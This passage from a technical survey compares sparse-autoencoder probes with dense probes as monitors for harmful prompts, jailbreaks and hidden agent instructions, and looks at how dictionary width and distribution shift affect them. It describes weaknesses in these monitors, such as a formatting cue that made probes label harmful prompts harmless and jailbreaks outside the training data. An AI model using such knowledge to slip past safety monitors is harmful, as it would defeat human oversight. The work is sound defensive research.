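On a single safety dataset, the number of test prompts limits how small a difference between probes we can reliably detect. Suppose two probes have AUCs near 0.90 on the same balanced test set, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. Their AUCs must differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be reliable with 200 test prompts, and by about 0.01 with 2,000. If the correlation is only 0.5, these thresholds rise to about 0.045 and 0.015. The thresholds assume that the two dictionaries were chosen in advance. Comparing the best and worst of seven widths requires a larger difference.

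Chanin's thresholds suggest that a single run can support an accuracy difference of about 0.01 when accuracy is averaged over the 113-dataset benchmark. With five datasets and one latent, the difference must be at least 0.035.

A difference that passes these tests shows that one particular dictionary gives a better probe than another on that kind of data. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two public dictionaries. But it doesn't show that width caused the difference, because a second SAE of the same width, trained from another seed, might have scored differently. More test prompts can't fix this, so the researcher needs several SAEs per width, and the difference between widths has to be large compared with the spread among SAEs of the same width. With three SAEs per width, the $2.3s$ rule applies again, where $s$ is now the standard deviation of scores across training seeds.

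Public releases rarely include such repeats. As a rough substitute, a researcher can compare probes from dictionaries of the same width with neighbouring L0 values. If these probes differ as much as probes from two different widths do, the comparison between widths gives no good evidence of a width effect.

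## How width matters when the data shift

Larger test sets and several SAEs trained at each width make a comparison of widths more precise, but only for prompts like those in the test. The dictionary that gives the better probe on familiar prompts may give the worse one on a new jailbreak or in another language. Most tests of SAE probes on shifted data, including well-known ones from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, compare a dense probe with a probe on an SAE of a single width. They give only indirect evidence about width, through the kinds of failure they uncover.

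### Noise, spurious correlations and true signal

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide what a probe can learn from its training prompts into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern that holds only in the particular prompts a researcher happened to collect, such as an unrelated latent that fires by chance on three harmful prompts and no harmless ones. A spurious correlation, such as the question-mark latent they found, also holds for new prompts from the same source, but not for prompts from elsewhere. True signal, such as a latent for requests to build a weapon, holds for new prompts from both the same source and elsewhere.

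More labels from the same source reduce noise, but they can make a probe rely more on a spurious correlation. Suppose a harm latent fires on 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones in every source. A formatting latent fires on 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless prompts in the training source, but on half of both kinds elsewhere. A researcher who picks the one latent with the largest mean difference in the training source will tend to pick the formatting latent, because its difference is 0.80 and the harm latent's is 0.75. This happens about 71% of the time with 100 labels and about 96% with 1,000, assuming the two latents fire independently within each class. A probe using the formatting latent has an AUC of 0.90 on the training source and 0.50 elsewhere, while one using the harm latent would have scored 0.875 on both.

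A wider dictionary could improve this result or leave it as bad as before, depending on which latent splits:

| What splits in the wider dictionary | Latent picked | AUC, training source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither latent | Formatting | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Harm latent, into 20 | Formatting | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Formatting latent, into 4 | Harm | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Both | One of the 4 formatting latents | 0.60 | 0.50 |

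A probe trained on all the latents would use both kinds of evidence, so its performance would drop less after the shift. But a ridge or lasso penalty shrinks the weights on split latents more than those on unsplit ones, so the probe would still rely more on whichever pattern the dictionary represents with a single latent.

Dictionary width affects noise by changing the number of active latents. It also affects true signal, because a wider dictionary can split a broad latent into narrower ones, and signal is lost if some of those never fire on the probe's training data. Like a spurious correlation, this loss usually shows up only when the probe is tested on prompts from another source.

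Whether a latent is true signal or a spurious correlation also depends on the shift. A latent that activates on a phrase only in English is true signal for a monitor used only on English text, but it fails if the monitor is also used on French text.

### New jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in four jailbreaks, mostly role-play, and reserved two others for the out-of-distribution test. A wrapped request kept its harmful label whether or not the model complied.

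They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, in which the model only has to process the text of a harmful request. In training, the task might be to count the request's words, and in the shifted test, to repeat them in capitals. The shifted test had 3,850 prompts from different sources, including harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on new prompts from the training source and about 0.999 on the shifted test. Probes on a single latent could not fit even the training set. With about 20 latents, SAE probes were nearly perfect on new prompts from the training source but distinctly worse on the shifted test. Given how well they did before the shift, noise can't explain much of the drop. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite result because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would have less opportunity to learn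 minor spurious correlations.

The SAE probe could at best tie with the dense probe, because no probe can measurably beat an AUC of 0.999. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE latents to help clean the training data, which probably improved the dense probe too.

They also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which doesn't require choosing latents. The table shows how much worse these probes did than the dense probe.

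| SAE | Loss, training prompts | Loss, new prompts from same source | Loss, shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large after the shift. If these losses are in AUC, the measure Smith and colleagues give for the dense probe, the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.1% to 5%. A plausible reason is that the training source offers many redundant cues, so a probe can lose some and still separate the classes. Fewer cues survive the shift, so each missing one reduces performance more. Two dictionaries could therefore look equally complete on an in-distribution test even if one has dropped information that matters for new attacks.

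### Translation

Anthropic's 2024 bioweapons experiment is the main case in which an SAE probe handled a shift better than a dense one. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on synthetic prompts. They translated one of the synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64. With a dictionary trained on data that was 90% biology, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 on the altered prompts, compared with 0.90 for the dense probe. The gap was smaller before translation. In one example, a student asked about the long-term effects of pneumonia, once in standard English and once in text-message shorthand. The SAE probe correctly classified both versions as harmless, while the dense probe classified them differently.

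The advantage did not extend to prompts written by people. Probes that read the last token did better on those prompts than probes that took the maximum over all tokens. With a million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the dense probe was slightly ahead. Bricken and colleagues call all of this preliminary work, to be treated like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

They also found a spurious correlation that affected both probes. One latent responded to a style of document formatting and strongly predicted that a prompt was harmless. It fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones. When they added text in that style to 300 harmful prompts, the SAE probe and the dense probe classified almost all of them as harmless. The correlation was in the training data, so a different dictionary would not have removed it. Deleting the latent and retraining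 lowered the SAE probe's scores on most synthetic datasets and made no difference on the human-written one.

Kantamneni and colleagues got a very different result from translation. Of their eight shifted datasets, three change the language, three alter names or replace historical figures with cartoon characters, and two are harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Each dataset has 300 test prompts. The researchers used a dictionary of 131,000 latents because its latents had public descriptions. The dense probe generally did better than the SAE probe.

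In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. Here are four of the eight latents with the largest mean differences on this task:

| Description of the latent | AUC, English | AUC, French |
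|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor places and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Kantamneni and colleagues considered whether the probe transferred poorly because it used spurious latents or because its relevant latents did not activate on the concept in a new form. To test for spurious latents, they had a language model rank the eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then compared a probe on the top-ranked latent with a probe on all eight. Using only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. It failed on a third task, identifying politicians, where the probe seemed to depend on all eight latents. The paper reports an increase of 0.077 on that task, but the context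 implies a decrease.

These gains are small next to the drop of 0.35 for the living-room latent. With 300 test prompts, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. None of the eight latents had a French AUC above 0.65, so even a perfect ranking could not have found a good one. The latent for laboratory equipment, which the language model ranked last, had the highest French score by a tiny margin. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that its description may be wrong or that the French test set may have a spurious correlation of its own.

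The two experiments probably gave different results because they translated different things. A request about a pathogen has the same subject in Korean, and a language model is likely to represent that subject similarly in both languages, but "living room" is a particular English phrase. Bricken and colleagues also used lasso to select from all the latents, pooled over the whole prompt, and their dictionary was rich in biology. Their probe could combine many latents that still worked after translation, whereas a probe built around one English latent had little else to rely on.

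It is unclear whether width contributes to this kind of failure. Splitting could produce an English-only latent, in which case a narrower dictionary might have a latent for living rooms in any language. But the cross-language results in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* barely changed with width, which is weak evidence against width as the main cause.

### Leaving out whole datasets

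Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a broader shift using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. The 47% that are malicious include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Fomin merged two related datasets, then trained each probe on 16 of the resulting 17 and tested it on the one left out.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. A ridge-penalized probe on all 131,072 latents of an SAE scored 0.838 in that second test. The two probes used different layers, but that doesn't explain the gap, because a dense probe at the SAE's layer was slightly more accurate than the one in the main comparison. Fomin used a fixed ridge penalty instead of tuning it for each kind of input. This may have hurt the SAE probe, which has far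 more input features.

At a fixed threshold, the SAE probe was more accurate than the dense probe on 9 of the 17 datasets, but its overall accuracy was 7.3 points lower, at 74.5% against 81.8%. About 5.3 of those points come from a single dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. The dense probe classified 63.1% of that dataset's prompts correctly and the SAE probe 26.1%. This dataset has the most weight in the average because it is the largest, with 15,000 prompts.

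On Llama 3.3 70B the probes were close, with an accuracy of 83.0% for the better dense probe and 81.2% for the SAE probe. On Gemma 3 27B the order reversed, with 76.2% for the SAE probe and 68.3% for the dense one. The dense probe's threshold may have caused its low accuracy on Gemma. Its AUC there was 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama, even though its accuracy was more than 13 points lower. It apparently ranked prompts well but put many of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

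To look for spurious correlations, Fomin measured how much each latent's weight depends on any one dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight with all the datasets in training and $w_j^{(-i)}$ the weight without dataset $i$, the latent's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means that the weight is stable. A value below 0.5 means that leaving out one of the datasets removes at least half of the weight, and Fomin calls such a latent a shortcut. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The Llama count rises from 7 to 28 as the cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

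Removing the shortcuts made almost no difference. AUC fell by 0.001 on Llama, and accuracy rose by 0.7 points on Gemma. Other latents evidently carried much the same information. This makes it hard to fix a probe by deleting a few suspicious latents, and a wider dictionary could make it harder by spreading the same cue over more latents.

Fomin also trained a linear classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with SAE latents and 86.4% of the time with raw activations from the same layer. The SAE therefore makes a prompt's source easier for a linear probe to detect, which gives the probe more opportunity to learn spurious correlations. The SAE has 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. A wider dictionary might make the source even easier to detect, but Fomin did not test one.

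Spurious correlations and true signal also overlap in the activations themselves. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and retrained the dense probe. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some directions that identify the dataset must therefore also help detect attacks.

### Useful latents that the training data don't select

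In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, or whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 131,000-latent SAEs for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and trained probes on 2,000 questions about short passages. To shift the data, they tested the probes on similar questions from another dataset, yes-or-no questions, equations with undefined variables, and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities.

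On the training dataset, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and the dense probe about 90%. Both had mixed results on the other datasets. At the later of the two layers tested, several latents and the dense probe did well on equations. Some of the best latents matched the dense probe on the similar questions, and some did well on celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions. The dense probe's accuracy on the shifted data also varied a lot when Heindrich and colleagues trained it on a different sample of questions.

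They then searched for the best latent on each dataset using that dataset's own labels, and found one with an accuracy above 80% every time. Luck can't explain this, because even on the smallest dataset, with 484 questions, the best of 131,000 useless latents would reach only about 60%. At the earlier layer, the dictionary contained good latents for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the standard search, which used the original training questions, had selected different ones.

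A wider dictionary might contain more useful latents, but that would help little if selecting latents with labels from one source yields the wrong ones. When Heindrich and colleagues combined up to five latents, accuracy rose on the training dataset but was no better than the best single latent's on shifted data.

### The same request with different latents

A shift can change which latents a prompt activates even when the prompt's subject stays the same. Mei and Ma altered 1,000 ordinary prompts and recorded which latents were active on the same word before and after each change. They measured overlap as the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The table gives averages over 27 SAEs on eight language models.

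| Change to the prompt | Overlap | Share of active latents that are new |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.38 | 46% |
| Distracting task added | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction about how to respond added | 0.39 | 45% |
| Request placed in a format template | 0.38 | 50% |
| Punctuation added | 0.69 | 20% |
| One or more words replaced | 0.78 | 13% |

Adding text around a request replaced nearly half of the active latents, even though the SAE was applied to the same word. Yet the AUC of Mei and Ma's two safety probes stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change. These probes use hundreds of latents, so changes in some of them can cancel out or barely affect the total.

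Their decisions were less stable, with between 4.2% and 9.5% changing, because Mei and Ma set the threshold on unaltered prompts and kept it fixed. A change that lowers the scores of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts hardly affects AUC, but it can push many harmful prompts below the threshold.

A small number of latents caused most of the errors. For each prompt, Mei and Ma identified up to 20 latents that moved in a consistent direction across several versions of the same change. Resetting those latents to their original values in the probe's input reversed about 72% of the wrong decisions.

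If latents in a wider dictionary respond to narrower contexts, wrapping a request should replace even more of them. Mei and Ma used only one width per language model, between 16,384 and 65,536, so their data can't show whether this happens. The safety probes also show that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean a poor AUC.

### Competing explanations

These experiments differ in much more than the kind of shift:

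| Study | Width | Probe on the SAE | Better after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Not stated in the text | 1 to 50 latents, refit without a penalty | Dense |
| Bricken and colleagues | 1M for Claude 3 Sonnet | Lasso on all latents | SAE on translated and encoded text, not on human-written prompts |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 131k | Lasso on selected latents | Usually dense |
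| Heindrich and colleagues | 131k | 1 to 5 latents | Mixed |
| Fomin | 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B | Ridge on all latents | Dense on Llama, SAE on Gemma by accuracy |
| Mei and Ma | 65,536 and 32,768 | Elastic net on all latents | No dense probe |

Missing information is the explanation with the clearest support. The reconstruction probes had no latents to select and still lost 0.039 to 0.048 on new jailbreaks. Bricken and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a classifier on the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then gave its output to the SAE probe as an extra input. This closed the gap where the SAE probe had done worse than the dense probe. If missing information were the whole problem, a wider dictionary should help a little, since it reconstructs more of the activation. A poor encoder could also contribute by activating the wrong latents for unfamiliar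 prompts.

Overly specific latents would imply the opposite about width. The English-only latent is the best-documented case, and the separate latents for different kinds of unanswerable question look similar. Further splitting in a wider dictionary would make such latents more common, so a probe on a few of them should transfer worse. Probes on reconstructions are less sensitive to splitting and should suffer much less. Comparing both kinds of probe at several widths on shifted data would help distinguish the two explanations.

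The text used to train the SAE matters at any width. Gemma Scope's chat SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap between Smith and colleagues' SAE probes and the dense probe, and training an SAE on chat data from scratch worked about as well. Adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference, although Smith and colleagues thought their measurements might be too noisy to detect one.

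Bricken and colleagues similarly improved their SAE probes on every dataset except the human-written one by training the SAE on more biology data. They also had to use the same conversation markers when training the language model, the SAE and the probe. A wider dictionary has room for more rare concepts, but its training text determines which ones it learns. Widening a dictionary trained on general web text might mostly add latents unrelated to harmful requests.

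Pooling explains part of Anthropic's result but not DeepMind's. Taking the maximum over all tokens let Bricken and colleagues' SAE probes beat dense probes on the synthetic datasets, though the dense baselines were weak. Pooling also gave the probes about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which the team suspects led to overfitting on synthetic text. Smith and colleagues found pooling only slightly better than reading the token that ends the user's message. They suggest that the model has already gathered the evidence of harm by that token.

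When Fomin moved the probe a few tokens, from the end of the user's message to the last token, the SAE probe's average AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.904 on datasets that contained both classes. The share of shortcuts among its top latents also rose, from 30% to 46%. Because pooling activates far more latents in a wide dictionary than in a narrow one, any effect of width on transfer could depend on which tokens the probe reads.

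There may also be no small set of latents that represents harmful intent. Smith and colleagues had assumed it was a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, but the labels may instead follow a vague boundary that depends on the judgment of the people who wrote the datasets. They acknowledge that this would make the dense probe's near-perfect transfer surprising. The limit on the number of latents also cannot explain Fomin's result on Llama, where the SAE probe used the whole dictionary and still did worse. If harm depends on many latents, it is especially important to tune $k$ separately for each width.

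Smith and colleagues think several of these causes are at work, and they add another. Even if the SAE has no faults, its dictionary may represent spurious correlations just as well as true signal. Restricting a probe to a few latents would then not make it more likely to rely on the signal. Fomin's finding that SAE latents clearly reveal a prompt's source supports this view.

### Would a perfect dictionary help?

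Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind work and Kantamneni and colleagues' study, argued on X that a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have produced better probes. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed, saying that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into human-understandable latents, he would not necessarily expect sparse probes to generalize much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is.

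A reader of Smith and colleagues' post suggested one way this could happen. The model might have a concept that closely matches what the dataset labels as harmful intent but differs in some cases. A perfect SAE would find the model's concept, so a one-latent probe would get those cases wrong, while a dense probe can adjust its direction to fit the labels. Smith and colleagues say they are now much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe on shifted data.

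Nanda replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is one of them. He would have accepted an SAE probe slightly worse than the dense one. He took the large gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a concept the model uses or because the SAE was poor. He also said he had lost confidence in SAEs because of several disappointing applications and known defects, not just this experiment.

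Marks's objection is strong against conclusions drawn from sparse probes, but it doesn't apply to the reconstruction results. A complete dictionary would reconstruct the activation exactly, so a probe on that reconstruction would match the dense probe. The loss of up to 0.048 is therefore a limitation of the SAEs. His argument does undermine the idea that sparse probes must transfer better as dictionaries grow toward a complete list of the model's concepts, because even with a complete list, the probe would still choose concepts using labels from one source.

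Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed gender-related latents from a classifier of people's professions without needing gender labels. Another researcher's simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later worked on the same task, which made Marks less confident that his approach would work on harder ones. Kantamneni and colleagues' pruning experiment was a version of this test in which a language model, rather than people, judged the latents, and it recovered only a small part of the loss.

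A wider dictionary could help someone who removes misleading latents from a probe if it gives a misleading cue its own latent, separate from the evidence of harm. But it could also split the cue into dozens of latents, and the probe could still use any that the person failed to remove.

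## Why published width comparisons disagree

Most of the studies of shifted data tested only one width each. At least six other studies tested several widths, mostly on new examples from the same source as the training data. One found that wider dictionaries contained better latents for probing, while another found that probes on wider dictionaries scored worse. The rest found little effect, found an effect that varied by dataset, or didn't compare their widths directly. The designs differ so much that some of these results may not conflict.

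### What the comparisons found

The earliest of these results is also the most favourable to wide dictionaries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model whose activation vector has 768 entries. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on subjects such as sentiment and language. For each task they fitted a separate logistic probe to every latent and recorded the loss of the best one:

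$$\min_{j}\ \min_{w,b}\ \ell_j(w,b),$$

where $\ell_j(w,b)$ is the average logistic loss of the score $w z_j + b$. This loss generally fell as the dictionary widened. As L0 increased, the loss fell at first and then rose again. It was worse at an L0 of 512, which is no longer sparse for a vector of 768 entries.

Leask and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model, using eight SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304 and L0 values between 35 and 44. They trained probes on 1 latent and on 50 latents for eight datasets, including review sentiment and language identification. They describe the effect of width as complex and dependent on the dataset. The widest SAE had 58% lower reconstruction error than the narrowest, but better reconstruction did not reliably produce better probes. They advise trying several widths for each task.

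Before settling on the three widths in their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on every Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,024 examples per dataset where available and a wide range of $k$. Average test AUC rose with L0 and with $k$ but hardly depended on width. When they averaged over all datasets, L0 values and values of $k$, they found that narrower SAEs did better, with a slope they describe as almost zero.

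Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents in seven designs, using the same text in the same order for each. The accuracy of probes that used 1, 2 or 5 latents stayed within a narrow range across widths, designs and L0 values. The other scores in their benchmark changed more. Reconstruction and the accuracy of latent descriptions generally improved with width. In most designs, absorption got worse as width increased, and so did scores on a test of removing a misleading cue from a probe, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on that test.

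The benchmark showed similar trends in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents. For probing, the reported trend was across layers, with later ones giving better probes. In the benchmark's most safety-related test, which involves removing dangerous biology knowledge from the model, SAEs at the last layer tested scored near zero at every width.

Of the six studies, only the one by Gallifant and colleagues compares widths on safety classification. They trained ridge-penalized classifiers on all the latents, summed over the prompt's tokens. The mean score fell as width increased in every setting, most steeply when they didn't convert each sum to a 0 or a 1. This surprised them because an earlier post by Kantamneni's team had reported the opposite for probes on selected latents. That team's finished paper reports a nearly flat slope, which removes most of the contradiction.

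The newest of the six, *Shaped SAEs*, trains a new SAE design at widths of 16,384 and 32,768, with the same L0 settings for both, and tests probes on 1 to 32 latents. The paper compares each width with a different set of existing SAEs and doesn't compare the two widths with each other. If the new design ranks differently at the two widths, the different comparison sets could therefore be the reason. On the 113 datasets, an L0 of 320 gave the best probes at both widths.

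| | Gao and colleagues | Leask and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues | *Shaped SAEs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Widths | 2,048 and up | 768 to 98,304 | 16k to 1M | 4k to 65k; Gemma Scope to 1M | 16k and 65k, or 16k and 131k | 16k and 32k |
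| L0 | Up to 512 | 35 to 44 | All available | Targets of 20 to 640 | Closest to 100 | 40 to 640 |
| Training examples | – | – | 1,024 | 4,000 | 80% of each dataset | 4,000 on 36 tasks |
| Latents in the probe | 1 | 1 or 50 | Up to 512 | 1, 2 or 5 | All | 1 to 32 |
| Penalty | None | – | Lasso, tuned | – | Ridge | – |
| Tokens read | – | – | Last | Average of all | Sum of all | Average of all on 36 tasks |
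| Effect of more width | Generally better | Depends on the dataset | Almost none, slightly worse | Small | Worse | No direct comparison |

### Two results from one layer of GPT-2

Gao et al. and Leask et al. both tested single latents at the same layer of the same model, so their disagreement can't come from the language model or the number of latents in the probe.

The range of widths tested doesn't explain the disagreement either. A very narrow dictionary misses many concepts and mixes others together (hedging), so widening it should help at first, even if later increases don't. But Leask and colleagues started with a dictionary even narrower than the 2,048-latent ones, so they should have seen this early improvement at least as clearly.

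A more promising difference is the value that the probe reads. Gao and colleagues used each latent's pre-activation, which is its value before the TopK step. Suppose the task is to detect weekdays, each day is equally common, and the wide dictionary has one latent per day. After the TopK step, the Monday latent is zero on the other six days, so a probe on it has an AUC of

$$\tfrac17\cdot 1+\tfrac67\cdot\tfrac12\approx 0.57.$$

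Before the TopK step, the Monday latent might have a value of 0.8 on "Tuesday", because the directions for the two days overlap, and a value near zero on an unrelated word. Its AUC could then be close to 1. Reading pre-activations would therefore hide much of the damage from splitting while keeping the benefit of new directions, and this would produce the improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. Scoring the same SAEs before and after the TopK step would show how much this matters.

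Logistic loss can also improve when accuracy doesn't. If a probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every example, its loss is 0.22. Raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11, but accuracy stays at 100%. Leask and colleagues measured accuracy, so they would have missed such a gain. This explanation fits the two results, but it doesn't explain why wider dictionaries had the lower loss.

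Luck favours wide dictionaries in this kind of search, though probably not by much. Pre-activations are rarely tied at zero, so the earlier objection that rare latents can't score well by chance doesn't apply. With $n$ examples and $p$ independent, useless latents, the best one lowers the average loss by roughly

$$\frac{m^2}{2n},$$

where $m$ is the expected maximum of $2p$ standard normal variables. The factor of 2 is there because a weight can be positive or negative. With 1,000 examples, the reduction is about 0.007 for 2,048 latents and 0.011 for 131,072, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. Luck could explain a difference of 0.004 between those widths but not a large one.

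The mixed results that Leask and colleagues found could be partly noise. If each dataset had 1,000 test examples, as in SAEBench, a measured accuracy of 0.80 would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Even if eight widths had the same true accuracy, the best and worst measured accuracies would differ on average by about 0.036 with independent errors, or 0.016 with errors correlated at 0.8. Noise alone could therefore explain curves that rise and fall by one or two percentage points.

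The best width may also differ between tasks. A weekday task suits the 768-wide SAE, which has one weekday latent, while a task about Mondays suits the 49,152-wide SAE, which has one latent per day. If so, the best width for a one-latent probe should depend on the label. The label should matter less with 50 latents, since a probe can then combine all seven days, but the effect of width still varied between datasets. So the level of detail in the labels probably isn't the whole explanation.

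### Averages that come out flat

Kantamneni and colleagues found almost no effect of width on average, while Leask and colleagues found effects that depend on the dataset. Both can be right. If a wider dictionary raised AUC by 0.03 on about half of the 113 datasets and lowered it by 0.03 on the rest, the average would barely change, but a developer with one safety task would gain or lose 0.03. An average over many tasks is therefore useful for choosing a default width, but it can hide how much width matters on a particular task.

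The slight advantage of narrow dictionaries in Kantamneni and colleagues' average may come from L0. Gemma Scope doesn't offer the same L0 values at every width. *Shaped SAEs* lists the ones it used from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Width | L0 of the SAEs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 22, 41, 82, 176, 445 | 153 |
| 32k | 12, 22, 40, 76, 155, 360 | 111 |

If higher L0 improved a probe and width had no effect, averaging over each row would still make the narrow dictionary look better. The list is for a different model and layer from the ones Kantamneni and colleagues used, so it doesn't prove that their slope has this cause. But the bias would be in the same direction as their slope, and even a slight bias could produce an effect that small. Their comparison of width and L0 together also showed that L0 mattered and width hardly did.

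L0 explains the other disagreements less well. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, it rises from 35 at the narrowest width to 44 at a width of 6,144 and then stays nearly constant. If higher L0 helps, the wider SAEs should do slightly better on every dataset, but they didn't. Gallifant and colleagues chose the SAE with an L0 closest to 100 at each width. The match isn't exact, since the nearest option in the 16k row above is 82, but such small differences are unlikely to cause a decline in every setting.

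The effect of L0 depends on the range of values. Kantamneni and colleagues found that higher L0 was better among the Gemma Scope SAEs, while Gao and colleagues found that probes got worse again at very high values. Karvonen and colleagues found that moderate L0 was sometimes best for probing, but their best one-latent probes came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. It is therefore important to match L0 between widths and to repeat the comparison at more than one L0.

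### Selected latents and whole dictionaries

For safety probes, the most important disagreement is between the flat results and the decline that Gallifant and colleagues found. Differences between the language models probably don't explain it. Only the 9B models have the 131k dictionaries, and those models scored higher than the 2B model overall, so pooling the models should, if anything, have made the widest dictionaries look better.

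Their probes differ from Kantamneni and colleagues' in three ways that could make width more harmful:

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available to the probe | A selected few | The whole dictionary |
| Penalty | Lasso, tuned for each probe | Ridge |
| Latent values | From the last token | Added up over all tokens |

Splitting should do the most damage to a ridge probe trained on the whole dictionary. In the earlier example, a broad latent kept 91% of its weight, while 20 non-overlapping splits kept 33% each. A probe on selected latents can avoid this shrinkage if the wide dictionary still contains a useful broad latent. The theory therefore predicts a decline with width in Gallifant and colleagues' results and a weaker effect in Kantamneni and colleagues', as observed. This prediction isn't certain, because a ridge probe can also benefit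 from width when harmful content raises many latents' activations at once.

Adding values over all tokens should increase the effect. Under the rough model used earlier, with 1,000 prompts and an L0 of 100, a dictionary of 131,072 latents would have about 4 times as many active latents as one of 16,384 when the probe uses one token per prompt, and 8 times as many when it adds values over 100 tokens per prompt.

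However, pooling alone can't produce the decline. Karvonen and colleagues averaged latents over all tokens and saw little change in accuracy with width. Their probes used at most five latents, so having many active columns could affect which latents were chosen but couldn't add weights to the probe. This suggests that the decline comes mainly from using the whole dictionary, and that pooling makes the decline worse.

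The steeper decline without the 0-or-1 step also fits this account, though only after the fact. Suppose one latent fires on almost every token, and its sum over a prompt averages 200 with a standard deviation of 50, mostly because prompts differ in length. A narrow latent has a sum of 5 on 2% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The variances are 2,500 and 0.49, so ridge regression shrinks the narrow latent's weight much more, even if the first latent has nothing to do with harm.

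Once each latent is converted to 0 or 1, the common latent equals 1 on every prompt, so the probe can't use it. The narrow latent now has a variance of 0.02, and differences in prompt length no longer obscure it. Wider Gemma Scope dictionaries have more rare latents but keep a group of very common ones, so they should benefit more from this conversion. Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting latents to 0 or 1 did not significantly help their probes. This is consistent with the explanation above, because their probes use only the last token and don't add up values over long prompts.

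The penalty's strength could matter as much as its type. If Gallifant and colleagues used the same ridge penalty at every width, it may have suited the narrow dictionaries better. But the best ridge penalty can rise or fall with width, so a fixed one could also have favoured the wide dictionaries. The direction of their result is therefore consistent with a fixed penalty but isn't evidence of one.

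The effect of the number of labels is harder to test. In theory, width should do more harm when labels are few, yet Kantamneni and colleagues found that it had little effect with 1,024 training examples, and Karvonen and colleagues found the same with 4,000. Kantamneni and colleagues also trained on as few as two examples, but those experiments compare the best available SAE probe with the baselines and break ties in favour of the narrowest SAE, so they don't show how each width responds to a shortage of labels.

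In Gallifant and colleagues' multilingual toxicity tests, probes on the whole dictionary got the highest individual scores, but probes on 10 to 50 selected latents had a higher average and varied less across languages, layers and models. Using every latent was therefore riskier, even at a fixed width. A researcher could separate the causes of the decline by training four kinds of probe on the same prompts at each width, combining either selected or all latents with either the last token or all tokens.

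### Detecting a concept and removing it

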